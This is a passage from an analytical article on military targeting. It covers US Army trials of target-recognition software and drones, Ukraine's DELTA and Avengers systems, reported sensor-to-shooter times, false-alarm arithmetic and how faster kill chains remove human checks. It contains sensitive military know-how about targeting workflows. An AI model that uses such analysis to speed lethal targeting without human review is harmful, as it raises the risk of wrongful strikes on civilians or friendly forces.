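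Joseph Welch, the civilian leading the programme, said on the same call that soldiers can reject false targets quickly because they no longer have to search everywhere. He presented this as a benefit, which it is if false targets are easy to recognise, but it does not help soldiers find tanks that the software missed. Welch also described soldiers' responses to the recommendations as a form of training for the software. Such training carries the same risk as the War College's self-learning controller.

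The Army has tested recognition software on small drones too. In 2025, at a large experiment in California called Project Convergence Capstone 5, forward observers could send a drone to search an area beyond their view. In *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, an article from the Army research centre that led the work, Lafontaine (2025) reports that the drone took off, flew there, searched and sent back the targets it had detected without further human action. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader who tried it, particularly liked the idea of choosing which of the targets detected by the software to nominate for attack.

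According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the centre adapted the software with an operational unit in 2026 and planned a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The developers train it on images from a range of environments so that it can find hidden and camouflaged targets. This prepares it better than a week of training on the wrecks at one range, but neither Lafontaine nor ExecutiveGov gives a rate of detections or false alarms, so it is unclear how much better it works.

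### Missions without shells, and networks in the heat

OpenAthena, software made by Theta Informatics, leaves more of the judgement to the observer. At Fort Sill in Oklahoma in February and March 2026, artillery officers and fire support specialists flew small drones and used the software to locate and label objects on a range. The software calculates where the camera's line of sight meets a digital map of the ground, so the drone needs only an ordinary camera, not a laser that an enemy might detect. The drone and the soldiers' radios still transmit, however. Wylie (2026), in *Soldiers Validate OpenAthena Software & Drones for Enhanced Field Artillery*, reported that the soldiers used the results in simulated calls for fire and that the software could exchange data with AFATDS.

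Her article reads like the company's own account and includes no times or location errors. The calls for fire were simulated, so there were no impacts to reveal an error. The trial is decent evidence that soldiers could use the tool and that the data link worked. A working link matters because retyping coordinates from one system into another wastes time and can cause mistakes.

OpenAthena was one of about 55 technologies in a larger Army experiment, some of them only simulated (Whetston, 2026, *CDF 26 Furthers Army Fires Transformation*). Observers followed a plan to record data, including how well the systems passed information to each other. A team at White Sands in New Mexico recreated jamming and weak connections (Miller, 2026, *CDF CFWE tackles DDIL, Interoperability to execute Fires*). But soldiers used OpenAthena in Oklahoma, and neither Whetston nor Miller connected it with the jamming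 in New Mexico. Neither published results, so we can't conclude from the experiment that OpenAthena works under jamming.

The Army has tested the new command network under harder conditions over time. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in *Army Modernization* (2026) that the Army's test command evaluated an event in early 2026 and found the communications "resilient and effective", though the event had not fully stressed them. The test command left some tests under simulated bad connections for later. In May, at the Ivy Mass exercise, a team playing the enemy attacked the network with cyber and electronic warfare. Every forward observer in the division had a networked device, and fire support officers sent the missions on to the guns. In *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, Bailey and Walker (2026) listed a shorter average time from sensor to decision among the goals but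 didn't say whether the division achieved it.

About 10,000 soldiers then took the network into the Mojave Desert in July 2026 for Project Convergence Capstone 6. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) draws on a reporter's four days there. Soldiers found the live tracking of positions and some of the AI applications useful, but they also said that equipment overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications didn't show all the data they needed. A few kept their antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The U.S. Army's own summary, *Army leaders* (2026), claims that the network had been shown to shorten the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, but gives no figure.

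The two accounts are compatible, because a network can be very fast when it works and often not work. Take the illustrative mission again, which fell from twenty minutes to 3.8. If the connection fails in one mission out of five and the soldiers go back to the old method, the average is

(0.8 × 3.8) + (0.2 × 20) = 7.04 minutes

This is nearly twice the time a demonstration would show under good conditions, and it assumes that soldiers notice the failure at once and still know the old method.

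### What the clock covered

Armies sometimes report how many targets they processed instead of how long it took. At Dynamic Front 26, an exercise with NATO partners in Europe, the US Army used AI tools to process thousands of targets a day, according to Defense Daily's *Army Worked With ‘In-House’ AI Tools At European Exercise*. That count doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. If "thousands" means only two thousand, a single reviewer working around the clock would have 43 seconds for each, but more reviewers would have longer, and "processing" a target need not mean proposing to attack it.

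The published measures differ so much that it makes little sense to rank the systems by speed.

| Trial | What was timed or counted | Reported result | Compared with | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Shrike | Making a call for fire | "Seconds" | "Minutes" with manual tools | Mueller |
| Project Talon | Sensor-to-shooter time, with no stated start or end | "Drastically" shorter | No stated baseline | Blanco |
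| African Lion | One decision, with no stated start | 3 minutes | An officer's estimate of 2–3 hours five years earlier | CBS News |
| First trial of the tank label | Nothing precise | Faster | No stated baseline | U.S. Army |
| Ivy Mass | Sensor to decision | A goal, with no published result | No stated baseline | Bailey and Walker |
| Dynamic Front | Targets processed per day | Thousands | No stated baseline | Defense Daily |

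### A brigade stopped in Germany

The software faced easier conditions in all of these events than it would in a war, though some included an opposing force. The outcome mattered more in Combined Resolve, an exercise at Hohenfels in Germany in April and May 2026, where a US armoured brigade faced Ukrainian drone crews. About 3,500 US personnel, most of them from the brigade, tried to seize a position from an opposing force that included Ukraine's 412th Regiment, known as Nemesis. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, said that reconnaissance drones spotted the dust from heavy vehicles and other drones then made simulated attacks on them. The drones knocked out so many vehicles that the organisers had to bring some back as fresh units to keep the exercise going.

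James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who had served for six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, described what is evidently the same event in another article for the Modern War Institute. He wrote that a platoon-sized Ukrainian unit, normally a few dozen soldiers, stopped the brigade "in its tracks", and he attributed this to organisation. The Ukrainian crews worked from a shared live picture in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield data system, talked directly to one another and already had authority to strike. American crews often saw parts of the fight, but the information moved through their formation too slowly to be much use.

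The platoon had help from the opposing force's ground troops and its newly formed drone unit, which the U.S. Army's *Eerie Company* describes. The scoring may also have been generous. Observers counted a hit if a drone merely hovered over a vehicle or approached it, according to *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany*, another summary of the Journal's report. In combat, some drones miss, lose their radio link or fail to explode.

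Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of the American companies, gave a different view in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*. Drones were already watching when his vehicles drove in through the only gate, and the brigade lacked the counter-drone equipment he would have wanted. Within hours his soldiers spread out and hid their vehicles under trees. Later they drove through steep gullies instead of along the tracks where they expected the drones to look. The opposing force still found them, but Watson says it needed ground troops to take advantage of what the drones saw. He also found that the drones went away when his soldiers went after their crews.

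Watson has a reason to defend his company, and Andreasen, who wants the US Army to buy DELTA, has a reason to stress the defeat. But they agree on the main point, as Watson admits that he lost tanks and other armoured vehicles and calls the Ukrainians' handling of the steps from sensor to shooter a "masterclass".

Nobody in these accounts credits the victory to software that recognised targets or drafted requests. If Andreasen is right, much of the delay in the American formation came from passing information between people and headquarters, and an army could cut that delay without giving anyone less time to examine the target. Ukrainian crews also saved some time because they didn't have to ask a distant headquarters for each decision, but this may remove a second person who could have noticed a mistake. The exercise can't show how much this affects the number of mistakes, because Andreasen,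 Watson and Euromaidan Press all describe what the drones hit, but none of them mentions whether the crews ever picked the wrong target. The drones were also mostly the weapons themselves, so the exercise tested finding targets far more than calling for fire or clearing artillery to fire.

### Plenty of drones, not enough view

Even with many new drones, American brigades at the same training centre still see too little of their area, partly because the drones do less than their makers promise. *Forging Lethality* (Logan and David, 2026) found that staffs plan with the maximum range and flying time, but weather, battery supply and a shortage of operators typically cut real performance in half. Ellis reported a similar shortfall at Fort Carson, where his drones, which could fly for about an hour at sea level, averaged thirty to forty minutes in the wind at nearly 6,000 feet.

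The other cause is how brigades work, not the machines. Brigades tend to keep forward observers with the units they usually accompany, even when those units have not yet met the enemy and the observers could see more from somewhere else. Reports from the ground also fail to reach the staffs who plan fires and intelligence. Logan and David want the Army to send observers further forward and teach every new fire support specialist to fly drones. They were writing in the artillery branch's professional journal, where a high opinion of observers is to be expected, but their proposal uses drones and observers together and doesn't depend on one being better.

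Sensor-to-shooter time starts when somebody detects a target, so it does not account for targets that nobody finds. If one brigade finds ten of forty enemy guns and fires at each within three minutes, while another finds thirty and takes ten minutes for each, the first has the better time even though it missed thirty guns and the second missed only ten.

### What a proper trial would measure

Andreasen suggests that exercises measure the time from detection to a correct decision about whether to attack. He would also count how often soldiers copy data by hand, and test the whole system with decoys, camouflage, out-of-date positions, conflicting labels and broken connections. Organisers can only judge whether a decision was correct if they know what every object on the range really is.

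They also need enough objects that are not targets. Imagine a range with 20 enemy vehicles and 180 other things, such as friendly trucks, tractors, wrecks and decoys. The software finds 90% of the enemy vehicles and wrongly labels 5% of everything else:

| | On the range | Proposed as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles | 20 | 18 |
| Other objects | 180 | 9 |
| Total | 200 | 27 |

A third of the proposals, nine in all, are wrong, although the software is right about 95% of the harmless objects. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes lets about two through, while one who accepts everything lets through all nine but would record a faster time. On a range with only one wreck, the same software could not make any false proposals, so the trial would not show how well either reviewer catches mistakes.

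A few successful missions are not enough to show that a reviewer is reliable. If a person wrongly accepts a share *p* of false proposals, the chance of rejecting *n* false proposals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming the cases are independent. Someone who correctly rejects 20 out of 20 might still accept up to about 14% in the long run, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, a trial would need about 300 false proposals with no wrong acceptances. It should also spread them over several reviewers and some long shifts, since people get tired and some are more careful than others.

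The fairest comparison would have the same crews carry out similar missions with and without the software, in random order, using the best existing rangefinders and radios both times. Timing should start when a vehicle comes into view, so that a missed target counts against the system, and the log should include how long the person spent looking. The test should include some requests that the crew ought to refuse, for example because a friendly patrol has just moved. Jamming should interrupt other missions without warning, and the average should include those missions.

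Much of this needs no ammunition, because soldiers in a classroom can review recorded video with planted mistakes. The Army already sends observers to record data at its experiments, and its test command writes evaluations. Live firing would still be needed to find out how far off the locations are and whether the network keeps working when everyone uses it at once.

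## What the war in Ukraine shows about speed and the observer's job

In Ukraine, unlike in the exercises, the enemy jams radios and kills drone crews, and soldiers carry out far more missions than any army could stage on a range. But nobody checks afterwards what every object really was. The war is therefore better evidence of how soldiers divide the work, and roughly how long it takes, than of how often they pick the right target.

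### From radio calls to a shared map

Soviet theorists of the 1980s wanted to link reconnaissance to the guns so closely that crews could fire at a target almost as soon as someone found it. They called this a reconnaissance-fire complex. Russian forces came close to it on a small scale in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and 2015, using drones to find targets for artillery. In *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) write that Russian units at Debaltseve and Donetsk airport routinely went from finding a target to striking it within minutes. It helped that the battlefields were small enough to cover with surveillance and that each battalion had guns and reconnaissance troops that would normally belong to a larger formation.

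Ukrainian artillery was slower to benefit. In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka began flying drones to improve artillery targeting, but what the drones saw still reached the guns through a chain of radio calls. Yaroslav Honchar, one of the group's founders, told Méheut and Konovalova (2026) in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from Ukrainian command posts, that the target had often vanished before anyone could fire. In response, the group created DELTA, which began as a digital map where users could mark targets. Other volunteers wrote applications such as Kropyva, which ran on ordinary tablets and combined a map with calculations that gunners had done by hand. These tools were meant to shorten the delay between sighting a target and firing on it, which drones alone had not reduced.

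The army largely kept to its paper maps. DELTA had about 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*, and has since grown to more than 200,000. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered forces at every level to use it, according to the defence publisher Janes.

### Between an alert and an attack

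James Andreasen, the US Army helicopter instructor who described the defeat of the American brigade in Germany, also watched parts of the DELTA process during his six months with the assistance group for Ukraine. In his Modern War Institute article, he describes an operator using Vezha, DELTA's video system, with thirty live drone feeds open, chosen by unit and area from a larger pool. Recognition software called Avengers searches the connected video in the background. When it detects a probable vehicle, an alert flashes beside the feed.

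A person then looks at the image and classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows. The label might be "howitzer" or just "car", and the object might be marked as friendly, enemy or unknown. The person publishes the result to DELTA with the location, the time, the image and a name that identifies who reported it. Other users can ask that person questions through a secure chat, and analysts or other drone crews can add what they know. The commander responsible for the area already has authority to attack, so he can assign an available weapon without asking a distant headquarters. Higher headquarters can see the target and redirect the effort, but they don't have to pass anything on.

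DELTA's "unknown" label is valuable because it lets a user publish a half-identified vehicle and leave the rest to someone with a better view. A soldier using Project Shrike, by contrast, accepts or rejects a finished proposal. Target determination in DELTA becomes a series of smaller judgements about whether the object is a vehicle, whether it is a howitzer and whether it is Russian. The process is weakest when someone decides that the series is complete. Andreasen writes that commanders set restrictions on attacks, but does not say whether the software would stop anyone from assigning a weapon to an object still marked "unknown".

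A person may also start with more than an alert. In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, the video showed green frames around Russian equipment, blue frames around Ukrainian forces and orange frames where the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame then appeared around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, which marked him on the map for every unit nearby, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The reporters do not explain who or what chose the colours. If software did, it had already classified the man as Russian, a judgment left to a person in Andreasen's account.

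None of this requires recognition software. Operators can study the feeds and place markers on the map themselves, according to an article on DELTA from CEPA, a policy institute in Washington.

A newer module called Target Hub shortens the step after a target is published. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's 8th Corps that DELTA now lists the units able to hit a target as soon as a scout or drone operator enters it, so nobody has to write a report and pass it up the chain of command. The report was slow, but each officer who handled it had a chance to ask what the object was. Those officers can still look at the map, but the attack no longer waits for them to do so.

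### Seventy percent of what?

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that Avengers identifies 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect an item. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, writes "in as little as 2.2 seconds", which makes that time a best case, while Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) calls it an average and describes the 70 percent as "accuracy". By August 2026 the ministry had widened its claim from vehicles and equipment to all enemy targets, as InternetUA's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026) shows.

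If 70 percent is the share of visible equipment that the software finds, it misses three items in every ten that the camera recorded, as well as everything under a roof or a good net. The ministry has published no false-alarm rate alongside it. Without one, nobody can work out how much to trust an alert. Suppose that 100 enemy vehicles appear in the video and the software finds 70 of them:

| Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
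|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | 91% |
| 70 | 70 | 50% |
| 70 | 630 | 10% |

All three programs find 70 percent of the targets, but a reviewer would have to treat their alerts very differently. In the top row, almost every alert is a real target, so the reviewer may stop looking closely. In the bottom row, the reviewer spends most of the day dismissing false alerts, such as tractors, and may dismiss a real howitzer by mistake.

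The rate also determines the reviewers' workload. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claimed in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that the software detects 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, a figure that CEPA dates to September 2024. That is 1.2 a minute for the whole army, fewer than the single reviewer in the earlier queue example could clear. But if the 12,000 are only the correct alerts and nine alerts in ten are false, reviewers have to deal with twelve a minute. Ukraine has plenty of people to share that work, though they may not be at the screens where the alerts arrive.

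The 2.2 seconds are only about one percent of even a three-minute mission, and a trained person who happens to be watching may spot a tank just as fast. The software is mainly useful because it monitors video when nobody else is watching. According to the ministry, it now analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. If each stream lasted only an hour, people would have to watch about 140 screens around the clock, without looking away, to do the same work.

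### From twenty minutes to three

A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that guns now fire their first rounds three to five minutes after a unit reports an enemy position. The officer said it used to take at least 20 minutes.

This figure measures the time from when somebody reports the target to when the guns fire. It leaves out the search, most of the target determination, the shells' flight and the observer's corrections. On the same day, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* reported the figure as the time from detecting a target to striking it, and attributed the strikes to drones instead of artillery. A reader of that version would think that the whole mission, including deciding what the object is, takes three minutes.

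The illustrative mission earlier also fell from twenty minutes to a little under four, but this is a coincidence. Much of the two minutes of human judgement in that example would come before Khartiia starts timing. An observer could study a barn for half an hour before reporting the truck beside it, and the officer's figure would still be three minutes. The figure is reassuring for anyone who worries that speed leaves too little time for judgement, since much of the saving seems to come from passing information on faster. But it can't show whether observers also began to report sooner, on less evidence, once they knew that the guns would respond so quickly.

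Part of the time saved may come from doing tasks simultaneously, which Andreasen regards as the main advantage of a shared map. Suppose that after a sighting, one person needs four minutes to confirm what the object is, another needs three to check for friendly troops, and a third needs three to find a free gun within range. If they work at the same time, they finish in four minutes instead of ten.

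One after another: 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 minutes

All at once: 4 minutes

The mission is six minutes shorter and each person still has as long as before, so this is a much better way to save time than hurrying the reviewer. But the gun is now ready after three minutes, while the identification takes four, so someone has to hold fire for the last minute. In the old chain, the guns waited automatically because the request couldn't reach them until the people before them had finished. With a shared map, the wait depends on a rule or on a commander choosing to hold fire.

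Other Ukrainian claims are more dramatic. Briefly's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking* reports that Myronenko, a defence ministry official who once commanded a drone unit, said DELTA had cut the cycle to around two minutes. The headline gives the earlier time as days. A cut from days to minutes can't describe the same process as a cut from twenty minutes to three. The days probably refer to targets that staff reported up through several headquarters, and the twenty minutes to a battalion that already had guns at hand.

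Hitting a target fast is also only part of the work, and a short time from last sighting to strike can leave out several nights of preparation. In spring 2024, a Russian heavy mortar was causing losses that exasperated Ukrainian troops. Drone crews had spotted it before but could not hit it in time. Artem Bielienkov, chief of staff of a drone unit, told Ukrainska Pravda (*Це те, що ми можемо покласти на стіл світові*, 2024) that his soldiers combined the sightings with radar data in DELTA to estimate where the mortar hid and where it fired from. They watched those places for several nights and twice arrived too late, before a drone destroyed the mortar on the third attempt.

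### Four hours, then fewer

Russian artillery lost its earlier speed when it had to cover a much longer front. Federico Borsari, in a report for CEPA with data up to August 2024, cites Russian accounts of artillery missions being delayed by up to four hours in 2022. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite Ukrainian soldiers who remembered nearly three hours between detection and fire. Yet Russian guns working with a drone also hit one Ukrainian battery while it was still getting into position. The delay depended heavily on how the Russians found the target and which unit was looking for it.

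Borsari blames a shortage of drones, slow processing of the information they gathered, poor communications, and unclear responsibility for different areas. Many units lacked the rugged computers meant for passing along targets, or used them badly. In the first months, the Russians could make up for this by firing more ammunition. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a journalist who saw a rocket battery fire 480 rockets at a single position. A barrage that size doesn't need an exact or recent report as long as the target stays put and there are enough rockets, but by late 2022 the Ukrainians were spreading out their forces and destroying Russian ammunition stores.

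From 2023 Russia sent so many drones to the front that several often watched the same Ukrainian troops. New command centres combined drone video, observers' reports and intercepted signals into one picture, and soldiers shared targets using smartphones, commercial software and Starlink satellite terminals. Borsari concludes that the Russians have been shortening the time between finding a target and firing at it, but he gives no later figure in minutes, so the size of the reduction is unclear. He also found that drones reporting to different guns got in each other's way, so adding observers could make it harder to decide who should fire at what.

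### Guns that still need eyes

Attack drones now hit many of the targets that guns used to, but armies still use artillery and rely on drones for much of its observation. In 2024, Russian crews trying to destroy a Ukrainian gun typically shelled its position first and then sent one attack drone after another. If those failed, they might use Krasnopol, a shell that steers towards a laser spot. The laser must stay on the target until the shell arrives, and a reconnaissance drone often holds it there. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans conclude that drones complement guns and push crews towards firing fewer, more accurate rounds. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, also finds that drones have not replaced artillery.

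The pattern still held in August 2025. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, another RUSI paper (Watling, 2025), describes how Russian drones systematically looked for Ukrainian radars, command posts, guns and drone pilots, and how artillery, rockets, bombs and attack drones then struck them. On the Ukrainian side, the three to five minutes that the Khartiia officer gave in 2026 is a figure for artillery.

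Drone pilots are on that list because both armies depend on them to see. A drone lets the observer stay further from the target, but its antenna gives off a signal the enemy can trace. Rubicon, a Russian unit that specialises in hunting drone crews, looks for such antennas, and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a report that it destroyed 70 percent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. According to Watling, the Russians want to push the pilots back from the front so that fewer drones watch it. When that works, the gun crews behind those pilots lose much of their view, and DELTA's speed in passing on targets doesn't make up for the loss.

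### Several people's checks in one soldier's hands

Fire missions also take less time when fewer people have to talk to each other. Alexei Hoffman, the former US forward observer, had done a version of the job in Kunduz, Afghanistan, a decade before he watched the two soldiers behind the school in Zaporizhzhia in 2023. In his Modern War Institute article, he recalls looking around for the people who would have surrounded him in Afghanistan: a radio operator, a fires cell, and an officer who turned the ground troops' plan into permission to fire. In Zaporizhzhia, the navigator used his screens to do all of their work in ninety seconds.

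| Check | The US chain | The two soldiers in 2023 | DELTA, as Andreasen describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | Forward observer | Navigator, from the drone video | The person who reviews the alert, then anyone who adds to the record |
| Are friendly troops nearby? | Fire support officer | Navigator, from a second screen | Users of the shared map, within boundaries that commanders set |
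| Is anything flying in the way? | Airspace staff | Navigator, who knew where his own drone was | Partly the shared map, which can show friendly drones |
| May the guns fire? | A commander or delegate | Navigator | A local commander with authority to act |

People still classify the target and approve the attack in all three arrangements. But in the American chain at least three people have to agree before the guns fire, while in Zaporizhzhia one man's judgement was enough. Hoffman attributes this to necessity, since both sides watch each other constantly and a vehicle that stops in the open will be gone before a request can pass through several offices.

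A soldier who watches the target and directs the fire himself has some advantages. No one mishears his coordinates, and he doesn't have to describe the target to an officer who can't see it. If friendly soldiers walk into the picture, he can stop the mission himself. However, he has no colleague who might know something he doesn't. Hoffman writes that the navigator knew where his drone was because he was looking through it, but that accounts for only one aircraft. A helicopter or another unit's drone could have been in the path of the shells without appearing on either screen.

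The check for friendly troops seems to have relied on the second screen alone. Hoffman quotes the American joint manual's warning that no single system, including digital trackers of friendly positions, should be the only means of clearing fires. There was no fire support officer who might have heard over the radio about a patrol missing from the screen.

The ninety seconds are hard to interpret. The navigator passed a correction and watched a round land, so the guns evidently fired at least twice. A shell takes roughly half a minute to travel ten kilometres. Two flights at that range would take about a minute, leaving thirty seconds for the target determination, the check for friendly troops, the radio calls and the gun crew's work. Perhaps the guns were closer and already pointing the right way, or the navigator had been watching the target long before Hoffman started counting. The navigator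 may therefore have had much more or much less than ninety seconds to judge the target.

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian attack drone team, described a much slower process. He wrote that arranging a single strike could take more than thirty minutes, much of it spent coordinating with friendly teams so that one drone's control signal did not jam another's. Hoffman, who relates this, notes that the delay came from coordination, not from waiting for approval. Jajcay's teams had drones that could see the target and people close to the front who could decide, but they still had to wait because they did not know what other friendly teams were doing.

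Failed attacks also add to the wait. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite Jajcay's figures that 43 percent of attack drone missions ended in a hit, while about 31 percent failed because of jamming and another 10 percent because the explosive didn't go off. At that rate, a team needs about 2.3 missions on average for each hit (1 ÷ 0.43). If every mission took half an hour to arrange, each hit would require about seventy minutes of arranging. That is a pessimistic case, because Jajcay gave half an hour as a possible delay, not an average.

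Jajcay's half hour doesn't contradict Hoffman's ninety seconds, because the weapons, places and clocks were all different:

| Account | Weapon | What the clock covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khartiia officer, in Méheut and Konovalova | Artillery | From a unit's report to the first rounds fired | At least 20 minutes before, 3–5 minutes now |
| Hoffman, 2023 | Artillery | One observed mission, with no stated start | 90 seconds |
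| Jajcay, in Hoffman | Attack drones | Arranging a strike, mostly coordination with friendly teams | Could exceed 30 minutes |
| Borsari, on Russia in 2022 | Artillery and other indirect fire | Delay to a fire mission | Up to 4 hours |
| Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, on Russia in 2022 | Artillery | From detection to fire | Close to 3 hours in some cases |

But they do point to the same limit. An army can save a great deal of time by putting the observer's judgement, the commander's authority and the link to the guns in one place, but the people there will know what other units are doing only if those units keep reporting it. Hoffman's remedy for the crowded air is a shared display of the lowest few hundred feet, showing friendly drones, shells and helicopters. That would help with drones in the path of the shells, but a display of positions alone would not show Jajcay's team which radio frequencies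 its neighbours were using.

DELTA already shares much of this information, so it can restore some of the checks by colleagues that the navigator lacked. Anyone with access to a record can look at the image and object. An officer in the regiment that Méheut and Konovalova visited opened the entry for a Russian howitzer and could see when someone first spotted it, which Ukrainian units had attacked it and how often. This history, which a radio request in the old chain did not leave for the next unit, helps crews avoid wasting ammunition on a wreck.

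A shared map spreads mistakes just as quickly. According to TechRadar, DELTA filled with wrong entries in its early years because too few people verified them, until commanders struggled to tell which reported equipment was really there. The later rule that a person validates each alert should help, but a user who sees a marker with an image, a time and a colleague's name has good reason to assume that someone has already checked it.

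The consequences of a wrong marker depend partly on the weapon. When the first of the three drones missed the running soldier, the duty officer sent the location and video to teams from two other units. Their pilots would see him through their own cameras and could turn away if the marker was wrong. A gun crew has only the coordinates, so it can't catch a mistake made by the person watching the observing drone, who is the last to see the target before the guns fire.

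The American army is moving in the same direction with software such as Project Shrike, which soldiers of its 101st Airborne Division have already used at a combat training centre. Hoffman points out that no manual states what the person pressing the button must be able to judge, and wants a formal qualification for the job.

### Nobody has published a count of wrong targets

Ukraine publishes totals of the targets it hits. Its DELTA system verified more than 130,000 destroyed or damaged enemy targets in two months of 2025, as Euromaidan Press reported, which is more than 2,000 a day. The public totals don't include civilian cars, friendly vehicles, decoys or already burnt-out trucks. If crews attacked one wrong target for every hundred on that list, they would have attacked about 1,300 in two months. The published record neither supports nor rules out that rate. An army at war has reasons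 not to release such a figure, and often it won't know when a target was wrong, because the drone that could have looked more closely has gone on to the next one.

Most of the accounts also come from places where things were going well. Watling says he studied a subset of Ukrainian units that had unusual success. RUSI describes Watling and Reynolds's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* as field notes, not an academic study. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans interviewed four specialists and two serving Ukrainians, and the Khartiia timing comes from one officer. Reporters are less likely to write about crews who spent an hour failing to reach anyone on the radio. The ministry that supplies the figures for DELTA and Avengers is also offering partner countries access to Avengers' training data.

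The accounts of who does what are more trustworthy than the reported times. Andreasen wants the US Army to buy DELTA, Hoffman wants it to rewrite its manuals, and the New York Times reporters were looking for a story, but all of them describe soldiers near the front finding targets and arranging attacks with few people in between. They had no obvious shared reason to invent this. The reported times depend much more on which mission someone saw and when they started counting.

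The information needed for a better answer may already exist. According to Andreasen, a DELTA record can hold the image of an object, the time, the name of whoever reported it and earlier observations of it. With enough of these records, the ministry could measure how long people looked at an alert before classifying it, and whether that time shrank as missions got faster. It could also count how often someone corrected a label, and how many of those corrections came only after an attack. The resulting error rate would miss mistakes that nobody noticed, but it would be the first one published for a system that soldiers use thousands of times a day.

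## What happens when the drone can strike or choose by itself

The three drones that chased the running soldier in the New York Times report carried their own explosives, so nobody had to call for fire, but people sent the drones after him and pilots flew them. Attack drones like these remove the gun crews and many of the officers around them from the mission. Software can also take over some of the drone crew's work, such as steering the last part of the attack or picking the target. An army can adopt either the drones or the software without the other.

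### Drones now cause most of the casualties

Boothe's *Drones Are Not Artillery Yet* (2024) attributed 80 percent of the war's casualties to artillery, relying on press reports that went back to June 2022. By 2026 most estimates attributed the largest share to drones. George Gurrola and Martayn Van de Wall, two US Army intelligence officers who had served with the American assistance group for Ukraine, wrote in a 2026 Modern War Institute article that drones account for more than 70 percent of Russian casualties. In May 2026 a Telegraph report, as summarised in the Ukrainian press, attributed over 90 percent of battlefield losses to drones.

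Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was calculated, and "losses" may include vehicles. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, counted attacks instead. He told CEPA that drones had gone from roughly 10 percent of strikes to about 70 percent in two years, while artillery had fallen to 10–15 percent. All these counts can overstate the drone's share, because if shelling drives a soldier out of a trench and a drone then hits him, the drone gets the credit. The exact share is therefore uncertain, though the shift toward drones is hardly in doubt.

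Armies still use guns partly because bad weather limits drones. Volkov's strike drones are dependable to about 20 kilometres, but beyond 30 they need light winds, a light load and nearly perfect batteries. Russian troops deliberately move in bad weather, according to Gurrola and Van de Wall. Guns can still fire in fog, but the drone observing for them may be grounded, leaving crews to rely on target positions found earlier.

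Guns can also hit groups faster than drones can. A shell covers ten kilometres in about half a minute, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes. A battery can also land many shells on a field before the people in it scatter. Most attack drones hit one target at most, and Jakub Jajcay's team needed more than two missions for each hit.

Boothe's other reasons have held up better than his casualty figure. Small drones carry too little explosive to bring down a concrete building. Unlike unguided shells, which have no radio link, they also depend on electronics that an enemy can jam. Jamming was the main reason Ukraine was losing about 10,000 small drones a month in 2024.

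Guns can also fire at a place where nobody has seen a target. Rochan Consulting's *Impressions from the field research trip to Ukraine* (2025) describes Russian artillery crews, out of range of Ukrainian artillery, firing continuously at areas where they suspect there are drone crews and supplies. Ukrainian units fire only at confirmed targets.

### The checks that go with the radio call

An observer who works with guns has to tell someone else what the target is. If she reports the truck beside the barn as an ammunition truck, a fire support officer who knows that a friendly company has borrowed some farm trucks can ask her to look again. A crew with its own attack drone doesn't have to describe the truck to anyone before flying at it.

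When the drone can strike by itself, the crew loses the second opinion that came with a call for fire, and the pause while the request travelled and the guns got ready. The call for fire also limited the use of shells, because someone had to agree that the target was worth them. Drones are cheaper and, as Volkov points out, depend less on scarce ammunition, so there is less reason to ask whether a target is worth a strike.

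Some parts of clearance matter less. No shell flies through the airspace, though the drone can still collide with a helicopter or interfere with a neighbouring unit's radio signal. The explosion is smaller, so friendly troops a street away are safer. But the crew still needs others to tell it where friendly troops are and which buildings are on a no-strike list.

The pilot sees the target up close and can still turn away. A drone crew working alone may therefore be less likely than the traditional chain of observers and gunners to hit something that is visibly the wrong target at close range. But it may be more likely to hit something it has misidentified because of its appearance, such as a friendly vehicle of the same type as the enemy's.

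The crew does not always decide alone. In the attack that CEPA describes, Volkov ordered the strike himself. His teams take objectives from headquarters but can also propose targets. A commander can still approve strikes, but may be in the same unit as the crew, watching the same video and hoping for the same result. Ukraine also rewards successful drone strikes with points that units exchange for money or equipment, so the people who judge whether something is a target can gain from hitting it. Gurrola and Van de Wall call the scheme controversial.

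Armies can now buy reconnaissance and attack drones as a package. According to Nordic Defence Sector, Sweden's procurement agency announced a purchase of both types in 2026, linked by the manufacturer's software so that one finds the target and the other strikes it.

### After a person has picked the target

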